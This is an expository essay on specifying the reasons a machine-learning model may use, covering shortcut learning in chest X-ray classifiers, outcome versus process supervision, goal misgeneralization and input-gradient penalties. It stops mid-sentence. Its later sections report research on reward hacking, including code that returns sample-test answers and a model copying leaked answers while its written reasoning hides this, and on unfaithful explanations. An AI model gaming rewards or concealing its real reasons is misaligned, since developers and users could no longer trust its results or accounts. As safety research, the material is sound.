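# At What Level of Abstraction Should Humans Specify the Reasons a Model May Use?

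## What it means to specify a model's reasons

A machine-learning model learns its task from examples rather than from rules someone wrote down, so it can give right answers for reasons its developers would reject. One much-studied case is the diagnosis of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. A classifier trained on hospital X-rays can learn to rely mostly on the tube rather than on the appearance of the lung.

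Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found signs of this in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest films, and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test films for drains so that the team could score the two groups separately. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased film above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model therefore did worse on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal. The overall figure mostly reflected how it did on patients who had already been treated, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set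 had a drain.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports the same pattern in a second large collection of films, CheXpert. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model that learned from both images and medical text, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. Their drain labels are unreliable, though. Of five films they inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but plainly showed one.

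A performance gap between patients with and without drains is also indirect evidence that the model uses the drain. Patients with drains may have larger lung collapses, which are easier to see, so a model that used only the lungs would also do better on them. Showing that the drain itself changes the score requires a different kind of test.

### What counts as a model's reason

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The training loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples, and gradient descent lowers it by repeatedly nudging all the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. As an input passes through the network, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called activations, which form that layer's representation of the input. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of correct answers.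 The model tries something, a scoring procedure rates the result, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.

Here, a model's reason is a factor that causally affects its output, so changing the factor would change the output. To test whether a drain in a film was a reason for the model's score, we can edit the drain out, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. If the score drops, the drain was a reason for it. Manipulability theories of causation share this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* says they regard causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects".

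The factor can also be inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked the company's language model, Claude, for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They identified an intermediate step in its activations that represented Texas. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. So the model was using the intermediate step and had not simply memorised the answer.

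A reason in this sense explains an output but need not justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws a similar distinction between the reasons for which someone acts and the reasons that favour the act. Hornischer and Leitgeb use the word differently in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025). They treat each neuron as a force that favours some propositions over others, such as "this image shows a 3", and compute how strongly it does so. They ask separately whether interventions on the neurons change the output as expected and whether the network's structure of reasons matches the world's. The plain causal definition is practical because an experimenter can apply it without first deciding what a good reason would be.

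People can easily confuse what a model relies on with what it encodes, what it expresses and how it describes itself.

A model encodes a concept if its activations carry the information. Researchers usually check with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the concept from the activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed that a probe's success reveals little about whether the model relies on that information. The team studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The team then deleted this information by removing the directions in the activations that a probe could use, one after another, until no probe beat the guess. Word prediction accuracy barely changed, from 94.0% to 94.2%. The same treatment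 for fine-grained parts of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing equally many random directions cut it to 56.5%, so the number of deletions explains part of the drop, but far from all of it. BERT therefore encoded both properties at the layer the team examined, but its final predictions relied only on parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues suggest that phrase boundaries may still have mattered earlier in the network.

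The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) pairs deletion with a second test, in which researchers copy the information from one input's activations into another's and see whether the output changes accordingly. Deletion tests whether the model needs the information, while copying tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. Deletion is a reliable test only if it removes the target information and nothing else, which is hard to guarantee.

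Expression is the appearance of a concept in a model's outputs or activations. In activations it overlaps with encoding, but in outputs it is quite distinct from reliance, because a model can rely on a concept that its outputs don't express. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a model that refuses a harmful request. The model has to rely on recognising the harm, but it should write nothing harmful. The paper's other example is a program that screens résumés, which may never mention gender and still score by it. An outside reader can see that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether the score depends on it.

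A model's explanation of its output can differ from what actually caused it. The degree to which an explanation reports the actual causes is called faithfulness. Asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but Anthropic found two parallel paths inside the model, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit. The explanation's faithfulness was therefore low. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave misleading hints to 12 models that write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Of the 10,506 wrong answers that matched the hint, 55.4% came with keywords about the hint in the reasoning text only, and 11.8% had no such keywords anywhere. A keyword such as "professor" counts as an acknowledgment even where the text goes on to dismiss the professor, so the figures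 are a rough guide to what models mention and measure reliance only indirectly.

### Why training leaves the reasons open

Training usually does not determine which reasons a model uses, so developers cannot rely on good training alone. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Similarly, a linear equation in two unknowns is underspecified because it has a whole line of solutions.

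Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of contagion, early infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, so a fast-spreading disease with short infections fits them as well as a slow-spreading one with long infections. But the forecasts later diverge, with peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. Which forecast the fitting procedure produces depends on the value of D at which it happened to start.

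Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance events in training. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. They also trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and checked whether "a doctor is walking" was rated closer to a sentence about a man or one about a woman. The versions had the same training data and almost the same test scores, but they differed in how far they used gender. The correlation between their gender associations and real employment figures ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

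A related failure occurs because the unwanted feature really does improve predictions on data like the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention skin photographs on which doctors had drawn ink around suspicious lesions. The doctor may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the best possible predictor for such photographs has to use the ink. They classify medical cases of this type as structural failure, as distinct from underspecification. The drain seems to be another such case, because whoever inserted it had already made the diagnosis. Ruling out a bad reason need not lower the ordinary test score when training is merely underspecified, but it will when the reason carries real information, and developers have to accept that.

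When a task is underspecified, a network could use any of several reasons, and researchers on shortcut learning study which ones it tends to pick up. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could sort the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position, and nothing in the data marked shape as the intended rule. It learned position, so it easily sorted new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once the shapes moved.

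Shortcuts in real applications follow the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Networks learn such shortcuts partly because gradient descent tends towards simple functions, and because the usual classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Architecture also affects which shortcuts a network can learn. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have used the position shortcut in the star-and-moon task.

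### A case with two features

A model with two weights is small enough to follow by hand. Let x₁ be 1 if the film shows the lung sign of a collapse and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if it shows a drain and 0 if not. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where 1 means "collapsed" and 0 means "healthy". In the training films, every collapsed lung has a drain and no healthy one does, so the two features always agree. The data are perfectly confounded because the intended feature (the lung sign) and the shortcut (the drain) fit the labels equally well.

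Healthy films give an output of 0 whatever the weights are, so they contribute no loss. Each collapsed lung gives w₁ + w₂, which should equal 1, and the squared loss is

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

Every pair of weights that sums to 1 brings the error to zero, including (1, 0), which uses only the lung, (0, 1), which uses only the drain, and (3, −2), which uses both. On a collapsed lung without a drain, these three models output 1, 0 and 3.

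Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) finds the pair (0.5, 0.5). The slope of the loss is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) for both weights, so each step changes them by the same amount. With a step size of 0.1, both weights go to 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, and approach 0.5. The pair (0.5, 0.5) is the solution with the smallest weights overall, which is what gradient descent from zero selects in linear problems of this kind. The resulting model has no training error, but it outputs 0.5 for both an untreated collapse and a healthy lung with a drain still in place, so its output does not distinguish a patient in danger from one who has recovered.

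The starting weights also matter. Because the two weights move in step, the difference between them never changes. If they start at (0, 0.6), training ends at (0.2, 0.8), and the model depends mostly on the drain. Signal strength matters as well. Suppose the drain is so conspicuous that x₂ is 3 when the lung sign is 1. Training from zero now ends at (0.1, 0.3), so the drain supplies 0.9 of the output and an untreated collapse scores 0.1. This is a small example of shortcut learning. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the model relies almost entirely on the more conspicuous one.

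Now go back to the original coding and add a penalty for using the drain, so that the loss becomes

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λw₂²,

with λ any positive number. Both terms can vanish only if w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1. The penalty selects (1, 0), which scores an untreated collapse at 1 and a healthy lung with a drain at 0, and it costs nothing in training accuracy. A specification is a requirement of this type, one that goes beyond low training loss and chooses among models which the loss cannot separate. Fel and colleagues state the general form as minimising the task loss while keeping some measured violation of the rule below a tolerance, and they apply it to large networks by penalising reliance on internal concepts.

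The example also shows how the counterfactual test can miss reasons. Suppose a clinic uses the (0.5, 0.5) model and calls any score of 0.4 or more a collapse. A treated patient scores 1. Editing out either the drain or the lung sign alone lowers the score to 0.5, which still counts as a collapse. A tester who checks only the verdict would conclude that neither feature was a reason, while one who checks the score would conclude that both were. When either feature is enough to produce the verdict, a tester has to look at the score or change both features together.

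### One rule at four levels

The penalty worked because the drain had its own weight, w₂, and somebody knew which weight it was. A real network has no such weight to penalise, so developers who want to specify "do not use the drain" have to choose the level of abstraction at which to specify it.

| Level | The rule | What developers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | The pixels that show a drain may not affect the score. | Marks on the films showing where the drains are |
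| Internal concepts | The model's representation of "chest drain visible" may not affect the score. | A way to find or build that representation, usually from films with and without drains |
| Written steps or principles | Diagnose from the lung and never from signs of treatment. | A model that reasons in words, and a judge of what it writes |
| Outcomes | Give the right diagnosis, drain or no drain. | Films on which drain and disease disagree |

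At the level of concepts, developers can build named concepts into a model's design or constrain the concepts they find in a finished model. At the level of ordinary language, they can grade each step of the model's reasoning or give it a general principle to apply. The outcome rule doesn't specify a reason, but it can still change which reason the model uses. In the two-feature case, a single correctly labeled film of an untreated collapse adds (w₁ − 1)² to the loss, so only (1, 0) fits. This requires someone to have such a film and know to look for it.

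In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Thomas McGrath of Goodfire contrasts accepting any learned algorithm that produces the required outputs with knowing how to write the program by hand. "Between these points there is a vast territory", he writes, crediting the phrasing to Daniel Murfet. Goodfire develops methods for the internal level, so it has a stake in that territory being worth exploring, but the description fits the other levels just as well. Someone who marks drains on films, or writes a principle about signs of treatment, is also asking for more than correct outputs and much less than a full program.

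Practicality and control over generalization are two useful criteria for comparing the levels. Practicality covers the labels, expert time and computing needed to state a rule, train a model on it and check the result, as well as any loss of accuracy on the main task and whether the method still works on large models. Control over generalization is how far meeting the rule in training determines what the model does on cases unlike its training data. A common measure of control is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the subgroup it handles worst. For the X-ray classifier, that subgroup would probably be the untreated patients.

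A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, deleting a forbidden input is often easy, but it gives little control if other inputs carry the same information. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned from past decisions to prefer men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

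## Judging outcomes only and leaving the reasons free

Of the four levels, judging outcomes requires the least of developers, who only have to tell a good result from a bad one. A hospital that buys a pneumothorax classifier wants correct diagnoses, and it can check them against later scans or a second reading. On this view, if the diagnoses are right, it shouldn't matter much how the network reached them.

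### The case for scoring results

Developers who restrict a model's reasons assume they know which reasons are good, and the history of AI gives some grounds for doubting this. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of research in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that used far more computation eventually overtook those programs. In speech recognition, for example, statistical models outperformed programs that relied on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that programs modelled on how researchers believe their own minds work do worse in the long run.

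He argued against hand-built knowledge, but a rule such as "ignore the drain" builds in much less than a theory of how to read a chest film. He also judged methods by performance alone, and none of his examples is a system that performed well for a bad reason. The history therefore supports the claim that human methods can be worse, but it provides little evidence about whether it is safe to let a model choose its own methods.

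The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this idea with a language model, R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, so they gave it no worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The score depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition, AIME, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model began to check and revise its own work without being told to. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. When DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, to make the reasoning easier for people to read, performance fell slightly.

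Outcome rules also don't need a vocabulary of reasons. If the best method has no name in any human language, nobody can write a rule that permits it. Sutton and David Silver think this is likely. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports that they doubt human language is the best medium for thought. Leaving the reasoning unscored may also keep it more informative to people who monitor it.

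Judging only outcomes works best where a simple program can check the answer. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models, neural networks trained to score answers, for its reasoning tasks because the model being trained learns to exploit them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. DeepSeek had no simple checker for general helpfulness, so it used reward models there, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage because longer use risked hacking. *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* points out that pure reinforcement learning had its famous successes in board games, where the rules left almost nothing to exploit.

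### What a single final score can teach

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under a standard condition on the data, outcome supervision is only modestly less efficient than process supervision, which scores every step. This weakens the common objection that one score at the end of a long task carries too little information. If a model takes 50 steps and fails, that score doesn't directly identify which step was wrong.

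The data are a fixed collection of past attempts, or trajectories. Each trajectory is a sequence of H states and actions produced by an old policy, or rule for choosing actions. Every action earns a hidden reward. Process data record all H rewards, while outcome data record only their sum. The aim is to find a new policy π with a high expected total reward, J(π).

The condition is coverage, which measures how well the old data represent the situations the new policy would meet. For every step, state s and action a, compare how often the new policy would be in s and take a with how often the old one did. The coverage coefficient is the largest of these ratios:

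C(π) = max dⁿᵉʷ(s, a) / dᵒˡᵈ(s, a),

where d is the probability of reaching that state and taking that action. A value of 1 means the two policies behave alike. If the new policy does something that never occurs in the data, C(π) is infinite.

Comparing whole trajectories instead can give a much larger ratio. Suppose the old policy made 20 yes-or-no choices by coin flip, and the new one always chooses yes. Each yes is twice as likely as before, so C(π) is 2. But the old policy had about a one-in-a-million chance of producing 20 yeses in a row, so the trajectory ratio is about a million. Because outcome data score whole trajectories, researchers had generally expected outcome supervision to need more data than process supervision.

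Jia and colleagues showed that it pays the smaller one. Their method fits a model that guesses a reward for each step, chosen so that the guesses add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. Any algorithm that needs step-by-step rewards can then use the guesses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of any policy π is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √( C(π) · log(|R|/δ) / n ),

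where n is the number of trajectories and |R| the number of candidate reward models. The trajectory ratio doesn't appear.

The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. The guesses might be too high at step 3 and too low at step 7, so that the totals come out right in the old data. A new policy that took the first step and avoided the second would then look better than it is. The argument that this cannot do much damage has two parts:

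- The setting is Markovian, which means that once the current state is known, the past gives no further information about the future. Among trajectories that pass through the same state, the errors before it and after it therefore vary independently. Independent errors cannot reliably cancel, because their variances add. If the total error is almost always small, each part must be nearly constant for that state.
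- States where this fails must be rare in the old data. The new policy can reach them at most C(π) times as often, so they remain rare. Everywhere else the near-constant parts fit together state by state, and the total error stays small.

The guesses can still contain constant errors. If they assign every path through a state one unit too much before that state and one unit too little after it, the totals are right for any policy, but the wrong step gets the credit. So the theorem guarantees that a policy's total value is right, but not that anyone can tell which steps produced it.

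"No harder" also allows for extra factors of H, the number of steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories with outcome data, compared with H³/ε² with step-by-step rewards. A 50-step task therefore needs roughly 50 times as much data when only outcomes are judged, which may still be cheaper than paying experts to grade each step.

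In other cases, learning from outcomes alone takes far more data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar polynomial guarantee for learners that collect their own data, but they also constructed a two-step problem in which outcome feedback needs exponentially more samples than step rewards. Ren and Xie found an exponential barrier where success requires every step to succeed, as in a mathematical proof. Nearly every random attempt fails, and a failure doesn't reveal which step caused it, so a learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories for a problem with H steps, or about a billion for 30 steps.

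Language models also fit the theorem's main assumption badly. When a model writes one word-piece at a time, its state is the entire text so far, so two texts that have diverged never reach a common state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage coefficient then essentially becomes the trajectory ratio they had hoped to avoid. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a matching lower bound, showing that with outcome rewards alone, the number of answers an algorithm must score grows in proportion to that ratio. DeepSeek's result is compatible with these limits, since its model already solved 15.6% of the competition problems before training and so had many successes to learn from.

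The theorem doesn't settle what reasons the model uses outside the covered data. Suppose every film of a collapsed lung in the old data shows a drain. A policy that will also read films of untreated patients then has a zero in the denominator of its coverage ratio, so the bound is infinite. Step-by-step scores don't help, because in the theorem they too apply to states and actions that occur in the data. The result weakens the claim that developers must grade steps to teach a task, but it doesn't address whether they should grade steps to control generalization.

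### Controlling reasons through the examples

Developers who score only outcomes can still influence the reasons, by choosing examples on which the wrong reason gives the wrong answer. The model with two weights shows how well this works. Let a share p of the collapsed lungs in training have no drain. The loss is now

(1 − p)(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + p(w₁ − 1)².

As with a single untreated film, any p above zero leaves (1, 0) as the only perfect fit.

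Gradient descent can take a long time to get there, however. The weights start at (0, 0), and nearly all the films push them towards (0.5, 0.5), which they reach within a few steps. The untreated films then slowly raise the lung weight, and the treated films, which fit best when the two weights sum to 1, lower the drain weight to match. For small p, each step multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − ηp, where η is the step size, so the correction rate is proportional to p. With a step size of 0.1, reducing the drain weight from 0.5 to 0.05 takes about 235 steps if p is 10%, and about 2,300 if it is 1%. But the loss is already very low at (0.5, 0.5), where it is 0.25p, or 0.0025 when p is 1%. A developer who stopped there would keep a model that gives the drain half the weight.

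Real data can fail to stop a model from relying on a shortcut even when p is fairly large. About a fifth of the collapsed lungs in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set had no drain. If the training films had a similar mix, that share may not have been enough to stop the network from relying on drains.

The obvious remedy is to balance the data. If developers collect more films of untreated patients, or count the existing ones more heavily, until p is one half, the same correction takes fewer than 60 steps. They can also make counterexamples, for instance by editing the drain out of a film and keeping the diagnosis. Group-robust training goes further and minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average:

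max { (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², (w₁ − 1)² }.

At (0.5, 0.5), the treated group has no loss and the untreated group has a loss of 0.25, so only the untreated patients affect the next update, however few they are.

Balancing films by drain, or grouping them, requires someone to suspect that the model relies on the drain and to mark which films show one. Arguments for judging only outcomes tend to omit this step. Developers who take it have named a forbidden reason, so the claim that judging outcomes needs no vocabulary of reasons no longer holds.

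Invariance methods need only data from several environments, such as hospitals, and look for features that predict the answer in the same way in all of them. Suppose that 90% of the films with a drain at one hospital show a lung that is still collapsed, but only 50% do at another, which takes more films after recovery. A model that used only the drain would do best with a weight of 0.9 at the first hospital and 0.5 at the second, while the best weight for the lung sign is 1 at both. Penalizing disagreement between hospitals pushes the model away from the drain without anyone naming it, provided the hospitals differ. If the data are perfectly confounded everywhere, there is no disagreement to penalize and no untreated group to weight, so every method in this family fails.

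### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The problem is more striking in reinforcement learning, where an agent can keep all its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue a goal its developers never wanted. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It is rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

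A repeat of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) shows how misleading an outcome score can be. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of cases, which could look like partial success. But a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher just because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. A mouse trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent rewarded only for opening chests, and trained where keys were scarce, went out of its way to collect useless keys once keys were plentiful. The CoinRun agent contained two different wrong goals. The part that predicts reward gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, but when the team made the wall permeable,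 the part that chooses actions moved the agent straight through it in all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall.

A few counterexamples helped a great deal in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough. The mouse was harder to correct and kept using location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

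The number of counterexamples needed therefore depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of counterexamples from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training needed about 10% in two of three games and about 1% in the third. They also proved a general version of what happens in the two-weight model. Training finds a policy within some tolerance ε of the optimum, not the exact optimum. If the share of counterexamples is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still fall within that tolerance.

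Their remedy is to search for counterexamples automatically. Regret is the gap between what a policy earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there. An adversary keeps selecting levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more and more such mazes, even though nobody specified that the corner matters. In theory, a policy within ε of the best by this standard is within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. In the corner maze, every adversarial method worked with 1% counterexamples, while ordinary training failed. In the game with keys, though, one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the attainable reward was wrong. The approach also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels and some way to find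 or generate them, which is much harder in a hospital than in a simulator.

When several goals fit the outcomes, it is hard to predict which one an agent will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more in their mazes. They trained 108 agents on one or two target objects in turn and tested them on 276 pairs. The preferences were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. A simple model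 predicted much of this from the training history. If that approach carried over to large systems, developers could choose outcomes and their order with some idea of the goals that would result, but the evidence so far comes from toy mazes.

### What outcome training teaches language models

Language models trained on outcomes also learn to use unintended reasons when doing so earns reward. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answer. The model learned to copy the leaked answer and failed when the researchers removed or replaced it. This counterfactual test shows that the model relied on the leak, though its written reasoning often hid the copying. Because the researchers planted the leak, the experiment shows that outcome training can teach a model to exploit a loophole, but it doesn't measure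 how common loopholes are.

Good outcome tests can keep such behaviour from succeeding. *X-Coder* (2026), a paper on a programming model trained with reinforcement learning, reports a manual inspection of 700 of the model's solutions. Sixty contained a cheat, usually code that returned the answers to the sample cases in the problem. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test. The other also contained a correct general algorithm, and it was the only one with a cheat among the 566 solutions that passed. Hidden tests work against memorized answers because they include cases where those answers are wrong, though this inspection could find only cheats that a reader can see in the code.

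A rising score is weak evidence of what a model has learned. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Training may have amplified a style of reasoning the Qwen model already had, or the model may have seen the benchmark before. Given 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but if memorization contributed, the model scored higher for a reason that nobody would have approved.

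Accurate labels don't fully solve this either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues had a model write solutions under one prompt and then trained it on those solutions under another. Reward hacking increased even though the outcome labels were perfect. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, so the model was probably learning from the reasoning as well as from the correct results.

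Patching the loopholes one at a time is also difficult. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers collected the exploits that a model had found in a clinical setting and retrained the reward model against them. In the next run, the model found mostly different ones. Fel and colleagues report that changes to the data or the loss alone also failed against sycophancy. They observe that a training environment specifies the intended solution only if it rules out every other solution, and few environments come close.

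## Specifying which input features may count

In the model with two weights, a penalty on w₂ selected the solution that uses only the lung. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) applies much the same penalty to a neural network, where no single weight corresponds to the drain. A person marks the parts of each input that should not affect the answer, and training makes the output insensitive to them.

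Specifying which input features may count requires no knowledge of the network's internals. It also doesn't require films that show a drain without disease or disease without a drain, which is a big advantage because perfectly confounded data contain no such films.

### How the penalty works

The marks form a mask, A, with one row for each training example and one column for each input feature, such as a pixel. The entry Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j should be irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. Each example has its own row, so the drain can be in a different place on every film.

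Sensitivity comes from the input gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input feature. A large slope at a pixel means that brightening it slightly would change the output a lot. The full loss is

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

Here ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to class k for example n, yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and θ stands for the weights. The first term is the ordinary classification loss ("right answers"). The second adds up the squared slopes at the marked features ("right reasons"), and the third keeps the weights small. In the linear model, the slope with respect to x₂ is w₂, so marking the drain on every film turns the second term into the earlier penalty, λw₂².

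Ross and colleagues chose to shrink slopes on the features marked by the mask, and not to enlarge them elsewhere, because a confident model can properly have small slopes everywhere. They preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features because people draw masks imprecisely. λ₁ is hard to set because developers normally tune such a number for accuracy on held-out data, and a model that uses the shortcut would score well if that data contained it too. The paper recommends raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal.

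The team tested the method on small networks with two hidden layers:

- **Toy Color** consists of images of five by five pixels. In one class the four corners match and the three top-middle pixels all differ, and in the other class neither is true, so either rule gives the right answer. The network learned the corner rule every time. When the team masked the corners, it learned the other one. This took masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.
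- **Iris-Cancer** joins measurements of flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that both predict the label. Average test accuracy was 92%, and it fell to 81% when the team removed the flower measurements from the test data. A network trained with those measurements masked did almost equally well with and without them.
- **Decoy MNIST** adds a grey square to a random corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. In training the shade is 255 − 25y for digit y, so it gives the answer away, while in the test pictures it is random. The network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. Masking the squares restored the accuracy that the same network reaches on ordinary digits, about 96%.

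Decoy MNIST is the clearest success, because the network could not have learned from the labels alone to prefer the digit. It is also close to the best case for a mask, because the researchers had planted the squares and knew exactly where they were. The squares also sit in the corners and hardly touch the digit, unlike a chest drain, which lies across the lung.

### Adding influence functions

The input gradient of a trained model doesn't show how the training examples shaped that model. *Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) adds this information with influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model would change if a training example changed slightly. The standard formula includes the inverse of a huge matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. The paper's method drops this matrix and keeps ∇ₓ∇_θL, which measures how changing each input feature would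 alter the example's effect on the weights during training. It then multiplies this term by the input gradient, applies the mask and squares the result. A marked feature therefore adds to the loss only if it affects both the model's output and what the model learns from the example.

They tried this on photographs of horses and dogs, where a network had been using source tags printed on the pictures, and on photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, where it had been using the background. To see what each trained network relied on, they replaced either the forbidden region or everything else with noise.

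| Photographs | Region replaced with noise | No mask | Input gradients | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs | Source tag | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horses and dogs | Everything else | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves | Background | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves | Leaf | 70% | 54% | 51% |

A network that uses the right reasons should do well when the forbidden region is removed and badly when everything else is removed. On the leaves, influence functions did better on both tests. The animal results are less convincing. The network trained with influence functions still scored 76% when little but the tag was left, more than the network with no mask, so it apparently still used the tag. On Decoy MNIST, the new penalty needed fewer passes through the data than input gradients but took longer in total, nine minutes against seven.

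### When a constraint reduces the data needed

A mask can replace a lot of training data. In Toy Color, masking everything except the corners let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Masking only the corners lowered accuracy until the dataset was large.

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, proved a bound that helps explain when a constraint saves data. Let τ be the average violation of the constraint that developers will tolerate. They have n labelled examples, and k examples on which someone has stated the constraint. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's error on new data is at most

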